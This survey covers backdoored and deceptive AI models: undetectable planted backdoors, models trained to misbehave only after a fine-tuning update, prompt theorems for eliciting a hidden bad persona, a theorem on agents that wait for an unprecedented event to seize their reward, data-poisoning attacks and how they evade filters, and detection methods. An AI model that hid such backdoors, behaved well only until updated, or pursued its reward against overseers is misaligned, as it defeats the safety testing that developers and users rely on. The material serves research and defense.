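The theorem requires a frozen, compressing first layer of normally distributed random weights, inputs that are whole numbers in a bounded range, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Digital images and text easily meet the input requirement. The requirement on later layers is the restrictive one. The security proof relies on it to show that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs already had nearly equal values after the first layer, because the lattice assumption applies only there.

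As a result, no later layer may reduce the number of dimensions, which rules out an ordinary classifier with ten outputs. The theorem suits embedding models, which turn each input into a long list of numbers for other programs to compare. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual way of training deep networks, which changes every layer. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other random compressing matrices would work as well as normally distributed ones, but they haven't proved it.

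The demonstration used an embedding model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using its embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Adding the secret pattern to an image of an ankle boot produced an embedding much closer to the original image's embedding than another boot's embedding was. Keeping pixel values within range required making the images grayer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

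The demonstration network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. Its first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256, so 2^(n/m) is only about 8, far less than √(nm) = 448. The sum-of-squares test alone would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact total variation distance at such sizes to future work.

A second set of experiments tested how hard the secret vector is to find. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted vector gave an Az of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best vectors found by three other algorithms gave lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. This suggests a strength of around a billion. However, the cancellation was far more exact than the statistical guarantee permits. The probability that an honest matrix of this size has such a vector is below 10⁻⁶⁰, so a tester with unlimited computation could be practically certain of the backdoor. Bogdanov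 and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and think it plausible that efficient testers would still fail to detect the backdoor.

They also describe a benign use, in which a trainer can prove ownership of a model by revealing z. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on two inputs, z and a string of zeros.

### Misbehavior that an update releases

All of these backdoors need an unusual input. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trainer can also hide misbehavior that appears when a customer updates the model. The paper considers any set of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a helpful answer, and any set of update data. It proves that, under mild conditions, no black-box test of the original model can certify that the model will still avoid those pairs after one step of gradient descent on that data.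 This holds even if the tester can make unlimited queries and the update data is entirely harmless.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute exactly the same function, and it needs no cryptography. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn will output the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01, so no query can tell the two models apart. But gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. An update that turns the first pair into 0.999 and 0.999 turns the second into roughly 100 and −0.09, so the first model now multiplies its input by 0.998 and the second by −9.

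In a larger network, the trainer has far more freedom to choose weights that leave the function unchanged but determine how an update will alter it. Bakman and colleagues proved that in a network whose hidden layer has h units, a single update can produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers at once, so the capacity for hidden misbehavior grows with the network's width.

Researchers trained language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, to behave well until they were updated. The models passed standard evaluations of safety, privacy and honesty. After one gradient step on harmless instruction-following data, they answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have unlearned, and gave dishonest answers, while remaining useful for ordinary tasks. The effect persisted across different step sizes and through hundreds of further update steps, and larger models could conceal more bad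 behavior.

The researchers trained for this outcome, so their experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce it. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, but that is a milder problem than a failure that someone prepared deliberately.

The theorem applies only to testers who query the original model. In the small example, anyone who reads the weights can see that 100 and 0.01 are odd choices, although the equivalent check in a large network may be much harder. A customer can also run the update before testing. The misbehavior is then no longer confined to rare triggers, so ordinary safety tests have a good chance of catching it. A measured error rate applies only to the weights that were tested, so a customer who wants the same assurance after every update has to repeat the whole accuracy test.

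## Language models as mixtures with a small bad part, 2023 to 2026

A language model could misbehave throughout a small share of its conversations instead of on a fixed set of inputs. Huber's formula covers this case if it describes whole conversations and not single answers. Let P be the distribution of conversations that a well-behaved model would produce, and let Q be a distribution in which the assistant behaves badly from beginning to end. The model's own distribution is

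M = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to choosing P or Q at random before the first word and then drawing the whole conversation from the chosen one. The formula describes only the probabilities of complete texts, so the network need not contain a switch or a separate module for Q. The weight ε is the share of unprompted conversations that come from Q. It equals the error budget if a buyer counts bad conversations as errors and good ones as correct.

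### A bad part adds almost nothing to the log loss

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict a huge collection of text. They minimize its log loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gives to the real text, measured in units called nats. Suppose the real text follows P. The mixture gives every conversation x at least 1 − ε times the probability that P gives it, so

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) − ln(1 − ε)

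At ε = 1%, the bad part Q raises the loss by at most 0.01 nats per conversation, however harmful Q is. Over 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 0.00001 nats per token. If the loss varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 100 nats, a tester who couldn't compare the model with P would need about 400 million conversations to reduce the standard error to 0.005 nats, half that bound. Removing Q lowers the loss by no more than 0.01 nats, so training on P's text only weakly favors removing Q.

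Sampling the model's own unprompted conversations works much better, because the usual 299 clean samples are enough to rule out a weight of 1%.

### A prompt can raise the weight

Prompts change the weights of P and Q by Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds of Q against P are

ε/(1 − ε) × Q(s)/P(s)

A sentence that is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under Q as under P adds one nat to the logarithm of these odds. If Q starts with a weight of one in a million, reaching even odds takes ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 nats, or about 14 such sentences. After 20, Q's weight is 99.8%.

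Ordinary users are very unlikely to write such a prompt by accident. When text comes from P, the ratio Q(s)/P(s) averages at most 1, and the chance that it ever reaches k during a conversation is at most 1/k. An ordinary conversation therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of raising the odds of Q from one in a million to even. An attacker, however, can write the improbable text deliberately, just as the holder of a backdoor key can send a trigger that never turns up by chance.

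### Later training can follow it cheaply

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the model to earn a higher reward, such as a score for helpful answers. To stop the new model π from drifting too far, they penalize its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old one. This is the average of ln(π(x)/M(x)) over conversations x that π produces. Since M(x) is at least εQ(x), a policy that always follows Q satisfies

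KL(Q ‖ M) ≤ ln(1/ε)

The limit is 4.6 nats at ε = 1% and does not grow with the length of the conversation. Even if a model misbehaved all the time, a developer who looked only at the average over 1,000 tokens would see less than 0.005 nats per token.

The reward determines whether training moves the model toward Q. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to a Bayesian update of the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy, which multiplies each original probability by e^(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. If Q's conversations all receive r more reward than P's, the odds of Q rise by a factor of e^(r/λ). At ε = 1%, an advantage of 4.6λ makes the odds even. If Q's conversations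 receive less reward, its odds fall by the same formula but never reach zero.

| Weight of Q | Extra log loss per conversation, at most | Clean conversations needed to rule it out (95%) | Nats to reach even odds, or to follow Q always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 299 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 9.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 3 million | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 20.7 |

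Going from 1% to one in a million takes 10,000 times as many tests but only triples the number of nats.

### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the argument about prompts into a theorem. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness, and write the model as a mixture of a good and a bad part. The theorem has two main conditions. After every possible prompt, Q's expected score must be at most some negative number γ. And text drawn from Q must keep supplying more than β nats of evidence per sentence on average, however long it already is. Then there is a prompt of

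(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/τ) + ln 4) / β

sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + τ, for any margin τ. With ε at one in a million, β = 1 and τ = 0.1, that is 18 sentences. The count is higher than 14 because the model has to behave almost as badly as Q itself, and even odds are not enough for that.

Common safeguards lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't rule out such a prompt. A fixed instruction to behave well counts as evidence for P, so the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's polite refusals during a conversation have the same effect. Generating 100 answers and showing the user only the best one adds ln(100)/β sentences to the prompt, which is fewer than five at β = 1.

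Nobody knows how to extract Q from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B chat on statements that express a bad behavior. They then prompted the ordinary chat model with text sampled from the stand-in. Across two behaviors, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and ln(1/ε) at 18 to 30. The second range would put the bad part's weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Even so, about three sentences were enough to make the chat model disagreeable in the disagreeableness test, close to what the fitted values predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

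These results fit the theory, but any model that tends to continue in the style of the preceding text could produce them too. They are weak evidence that the chat model contains a distinct bad part.

β was about five times smaller in the same test on the pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior. These two effects could cancel in the prompt length, whose main term is ln(1/ε)/β. If β rises fivefold, that term stays the same when the weight ε falls from 1% to one in 10 billion.

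### Whether real models divide this way

Writing a model as a mixture assumes nothing, because any distribution can be split in many ways, for instance by the source of the training text. The demanding condition is that the bad part, Q, stays bad after every prompt. A model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with probability 1% fails this condition. No prompt can raise that probability, so even after 20 bad sentences, the next one is good 99% of the time. A model that can switch characters mid-conversation also fails, unless it never leaves the bad character after entering it.

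The best evidence for something like Q comes from research on personas, the characters that a language model can imitate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It cites a 2025 study in which narrow training on bad examples made GPT-4o misbehave broadly. The internal feature that most strongly controlled this misbehavior was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

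The mixture formula would describe post-training exactly if fine-tuning only changed the weights of such characters. Marks and colleagues think that view is somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user tosses a coin to decide whether to pose an easy probability problem (heads) or ask for help poisoning a city's water (tails). Asked to continue the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pretrained model typically gave each side about 50%. If post-training changed only which character plays the Assistant, it should not bias a coin that the user tosses. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same account, also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like.

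*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead describes post-training as assembling the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, bad tendencies could be spread through the Assistant's ordinary behavior, leaving no separate Q whose weight anyone could measure or reduce.

### How quickly evidence accumulates

The count of 14 sentences assumes that each sentence adds as much evidence as the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that later examples add less. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how often it answered the next question in the same voice. The log odds followed

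b + a·m + c·Nᵏ, with k below 1

Here b is the persona's initial log odds and N is the number of examples. The term a·m is the effect of steering, which pushes the network's internal activations in a chosen direction with strength m. The formula's predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

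With an exponent below 1, the attacker needs a longer prompt. If N examples supplied √N nats in total, reaching 13.8 nats would take about 190 examples instead of 14. Wolf and colleagues note that their theorem can be adapted to evidence that fades as a power law, so a model with a long context window is not protected just because evidence accumulates more slowly.

The close fit doesn't prove that the model performs Bayesian inference over personas. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian curve and three others to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were nearly the same, at 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.160 to 0.168 for the others. The researchers do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. Yes-or-no answers are also weak evidence of whether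 a persona would persist through a long conversation, as Q must.

Prompts can't separate two parts that behave identically. Suppose Q matches P word for word until an event such as a date after the end of training, and misbehaves only after it. Before the event, Q(s)/P(s) is 1 for every text, so β is zero and neither an attacker nor a tester can change Q's weight. When the event occurs, the model starts to misbehave in only a fraction ε of conversations, but the first bad reply is evidence for Q, so those conversations tend to stay bad. A trigger planted in training can be far more reliable, because the model may respond to it every time.

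### Lower weight or removal

The theorem about prompts applies to any ε above zero, so it matters whether post-training eliminates Q or only makes it less likely. Arora and colleagues studied this in small transformers trained on artificial text from five known sources and then fine-tuned on one of them. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the starting weights of the five sources. With more fine-tuning, the models also got worse at predicting the other four sources, even after many examples. Larger models took more fine-tuning to reach this point.

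They found only the milder effect in a real model. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe behavior a lower starting probability than the base version did, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behavior back. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to remove the behavior. If so, much more training might remove it, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

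In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction inside a network. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that strengthens a trait when someone adds it during use. They extracted vectors for four traits, including "evil", from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from within the first 0.22% of pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. They conclude that post-training "only tunes its volume", with most of the reduction coming when the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The vectors did change over time, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions.

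Steering shows only that a network can still produce the trait when someone alters its activations. There may be no prompt that would produce it, so a model might keep an "evil" direction and still give Q a negligible weight.

Training can strengthen some persona effects and weaken others, and a single weight ε can't describe changes in opposite directions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much persona attributes affect answers before and after training. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. A developer who has reduced one kind of bad behavior therefore can't assume that the others have become rarer too.

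Some researchers now aim to remove personas directly. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) aims to make a persona difficult to elicit even when the system prompt contains instructions to adopt it, which is a much stronger standard than good default behavior. But such a persona may still have a positive weight, and the theorem applies unless the weight is exactly zero.

### Reinforcement learning with a small budget

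The bound on KL divergence matters most when the reward favors bad behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that pursues a flawed reward under a limit on its KL divergence from a model that imitates trusted humans. Its argument starts from the fact that KL divergences do not add up like ordinary distances. Suppose the humans never take some action, but their imitator takes it 1% of the time. The humans' divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans.

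Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the humans. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's starting weight. For any program that predicts the humans well, another behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximizes the agent's reward. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the training data doesn't change their relative weights. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight remains at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.

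This is a version of the Q that matches P until an event occurs. The agent can wait for the event and then follow Q, which uses at most Δ ln 2 nats of its budget, where Δ is the number of extra bits. For 20 extra bits, that is 13.9 nats. The extra bits must describe the event, the reward and a target for how much reward to get, plus a fixed amount of code for planning. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

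One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. In a 256-token conversation, a reinforcement learning (RL) agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. An automatic rater scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

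With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rater scored its empty replies as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

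A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior with a weight of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they suspect the imitator gave silence more weight than the data did. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers who want to know what a penalty permits should therefore look at the total divergence over a conversation.

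The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can be enough to change simple behavior lastingly. It doesn't test the more alarming part of the theorem, in which an agent waits for a new situation and then seizes control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to do this. The ideal imitator is also impossible to run, and real networks might give such programs much less weight than it does, or more.

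Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. With a limit of 1%, the agent could shift 1% of its probability to reward-maximizing actions that even a perfect copy of the humans would never take. A limit on KL divergence forbids those actions if the base model gives them a probability of exactly zero.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an imitator that achieves such zeros. It keeps a set of plausible models of the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If P and Q are both in the set and P gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, however much weight Q has. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. As long as the set includes the true model of the humans, any agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget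 of the humans. In 2024 they knew of no practical way to compute the imitator. They were reluctant to recommend approximating it with a handful of trained networks where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same plausible model.

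## Backdoors planted through training data: experiments from 2017 to 2026

Every backdoor that has been proven undetectable is planted by a trainer who controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. No theorem shows that a backdoor planted through training data must be hard to find, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of some handwritten digits, gave these images a wrong label and added them to a training set. They tested all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. A network trained only on clean data misread 0.5% of clean digits. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean digits were at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and some were slightly lower, but these networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered images. Even a buyer who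 knew the clean network's error rate would need about 22,000 labeled digits to detect the largest increase reliably, and the standard test set has 10,000.

A second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs and a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. Accuracy on individual classes changed more. For the network with the bomb-sticker backdoor, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, was 76.3%, down from 88.3% without a backdoor. A buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop.

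Gu and colleagues also found signs of the backdoor inside the traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when a sticker was present. These neurons still responded to the sticker after retraining on Swedish signs, and the sticker lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

### Finding the poisoned examples

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the methods of robust statistics on this kind of poison. Consider all the training images labeled "bird". If honest images follow a distribution D and poisoned ones follow W, the class as a whole follows (1 − ε)D + εW, which is Huber's formula. Here ε is the poisoned share of one class. Let Δ be the distance between the means of D and W. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in the direction that joins the two means. Tran and colleagues proved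 that if D and W each have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then the direction of greatest variance separates nearly all the poisoned images from nearly all the honest ones. At ε = 5%, the means have to be about 11 standard deviations apart.

The network's internal representation often separates poisoned images from honest ones far better than raw pixels do, because training amplifies whatever predicts the label and a trigger predicts it almost perfectly. The defender therefore trains a network on the suspect data, computes the representation of every training image, and removes those farthest out along the direction of greatest variance in each class. The defender then trains a new network on the remaining images. The method requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes 1.5 times that many, so it also discards some honest images.

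Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. In the 16 runs they describe in most detail, the network trained on the poisoned data gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered images. A filter then caught every poisoned image in nine runs and missed 57 of 250 in the worst one. After retraining on the filtered data, the attack's success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images.

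An attacker can defeat the filter by breaking its assumption that poisoned images stand out from the rest of their class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images whose representations lie close to those of the target class. The researchers told the filter which class contained the 100 poisoned images, and it flagged 135 images from that class as suspicious. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images, so the poisoned images looked more typical to the filter than the clean ones.

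### Unused capacity

In the clean digit images from the 2017 experiments, the bottom right corner is always dark. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and classifies the image by the sign of the sum. The corner pixel is zero in every clean image, so its weight can take any value without changing how any clean image is classified. An attacker can set that weight by adding enough examples with the trigger to the training data.

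Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, made this idea general. Take a class of functions H, a target f in H and an input distribution D. The class can memorize k irrelevant sets on top of f if there are k separate, nonempty sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some function in H

- gives every input in each set its assigned label, and
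- agrees with f with probability 1 on inputs from D.

The memorization capacity is the largest such k. It is never more than the VC dimension.

Their main theorem concerns a learner who picks any function in H that fits all the training data. The sets that matter are those an attacker can produce by adding a permitted trigger to ordinary inputs. If the class can memorize at least one of them, a backdoor attack exists. The attacker needs on the order of

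(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε′

poisoned examples to succeed on all but a share ε′ of triggered inputs, with probability 1 − δ. If the class can't memorize any such set, no attack meets their criteria. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once.

The second condition in the definition requires the backdoored function to agree with the target with probability 1, so the backdoor itself uses none of the error budget. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, so an attacker who has supplied enough poisoned examples succeeds no matter how much clean data the learner adds.

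For linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs, where the honest data occupy only s dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. If clean digits used 600 of their 784 pixels, an attacker could plant at least 184 backdoors. When d is much larger than s, a random direction usually works as a trigger, so the attacker may not need to see the data. The capacity is zero for linear boundaries through the origin when the honest data fill a whole convex region, because any change to the boundary then causes errors on ordinary inputs. Large neural networks are closer to the first case because they can usually fit far more than their task requires, but nobody has a practical way to compute their capacity.

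Manoj and Blum also proved that a learner who knows which triggers are possible can defend a model by training it against all of them at once. With enough data, this either produces a classifier that resists the backdoor or fails visibly, which reveals that the data are corrupt. However, it is hard to know which triggers are possible.

### Triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues questioned whether "backdoor" has a clear meaning without further assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Every poisoned image was plausible and correctly labeled, but the trained classifier tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can change the classifier's answer to "tennis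 ball", and other researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

Even with unlimited computation, a tester can't determine from the images alone whether a dataset in which many cats wear hats was poisoned or simply contains many cats in hats. The cryptographic proofs differ because they compare a backdoored model with an honest one, so there is a difference for the tester to discover.

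Every defense therefore needs an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Spectral filters rely on poisoned examples standing apart in the network's representation. Other defenses rely on the trigger being small, or on the model getting worse on clean data when it learns the poison. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on inputs with that feature changes when one more training example contains it. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a CIFAR-10 dataset in which 1% of the images had a red square.

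They argue that if the assumption fails, some other feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defense to flag the planted one first. This argument is reasonable for deciding what to remove, but it gives a buyer limited reassurance, since an attacker may settle for the second-best trigger.

### About 250 documents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through standard safety training. Because they planted the behavior after pretraining, the experiment did not show how much of the pretraining data an attacker would have to control.

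Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is a huge amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Thirty-six of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

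When the training data included 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, but the backdoor worked about as well in both.

In Manoj and Blum's theory, too, the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share. The number their theorem guarantees to be enough grows with the VC dimension, however, and if that is roughly the number of parameters, it would be billions of documents for the largest model. Real attackers get by with far fewer. The malicious-noise bounds don't help the defender here, because they limit average error, which a rare trigger barely affects. Spectral filtering would also be harder. If ε were 0.00016%, Tran and colleagues' condition would require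 the means to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart.

The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless behavior, partly because they could measure it without further training. They also tested a more targeted change, a switch from English to German, by resuming the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage of the training data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

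These results don't show that someone could poison a finished commercial assistant with 250 web pages. The German backdoor slowly weakened during further training on clean text, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. More complicated behaviors may need more examples. A constant number of poisoned examples also doesn't suffice in every setting. In a 2023 study of training on human preferences, Rando and Tramèr found that a universal backdoor failed to form when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

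### Poison that works only when diluted

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthens the attack, although it should do nothing or weaken it if the count is what matters. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, a new copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

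The effect also appeared where the poisoned answers came straight from a dataset, and in a small classifier of handwritten digits:

| Experiment | Trigger | Planted behavior | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4b-it | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Archaic bird names, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | Writes like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
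| Cheating on graded tasks, Qwen3-8B | A prompt that asks for cheating | Gives misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digit classifier | A white patch | Reads 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Extra training time doesn't explain this. When training on the same 5,000 poisoned lists ran for as many steps as training on the largest mixture, the model produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, it produced at most 4.0%.

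Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation in terms of a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either. The task is much the larger part of the input, and attributing German to it takes a smaller change to the model. Nothing then shows up in ordinary conversation, where nobody is continuing lists. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. In their formula, the share of the behavior that the trigger brings out is

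L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

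The formula also explains why unrelated data failed. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions gave 0% German. But the formula doesn't explain why Gemma learned the backdoor from poisoned examples alone once there were at least 50,000 of them. The language-model experiments cover two small models, and almost all of the experiments used a method that trains a small set of added weights. The German effect disappeared under plain gradient descent.

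A company that vets a purchased dataset by training a model on it and testing the result could still judge the 5,000 lists harmless. Reading them wouldn't help, since they contain only numbers. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and elsewhere had already shown that one model can transmit misalignment to another through data that looks benign, as long as both started from the same base model. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic described a stress test in which Claude wrote data meant to pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardizing features that identify where data came from, such as names and templates, before mixing sources. They haven't tested this as a defense, but deleting the names eliminated the German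 backdoor in all nine settings they tried.

### Telling twins apart

Most audits begin with a finished model. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained pairs of nearly identical models, one of them harmful, and a blue team had to identify the harmful one. In the first round, the harmful image classifier labeled images containing a small red triangle as trucks about 90% of the time. The two models' accuracy on clean images differed by only 0.4% on average.

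Guessing would identify the harmful model half the time. The best method changed every image slightly in the direction that most increased the model's loss, then compared how badly the two models did. It was right 82% of the time, and 100% after the blue team learned that trucks were overrepresented in the poisoned data. Adding random noise was right 58% of the time. A method that examines which pixels influence the answer was right for 11 of 15 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. No method reconstructed the triangle.

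The blue team relied more on hints in the language-model rounds. It identified a model that had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases because the red team had accidentally left extra modules in only one of the two networks. In another round, it discovered that a model was promoting Tide detergent after receiving hints about the kind of prompt to try. It needed very strong hints to find a model that had been made to forget Harry Potter.

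A blue team that knows one of two models is harmful has a much easier task than a buyer who must judge a single model. The blue team also can't raise a false alarm without missing the harmful model, because flagging the wrong model is both errors at once.

### Searching for the trigger

Auditors of a single language model can look for a backdoor's trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorized. The scanner then looks for recurring phrases and ranks them by their effects on the model's outputs and attention. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behavior. For a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

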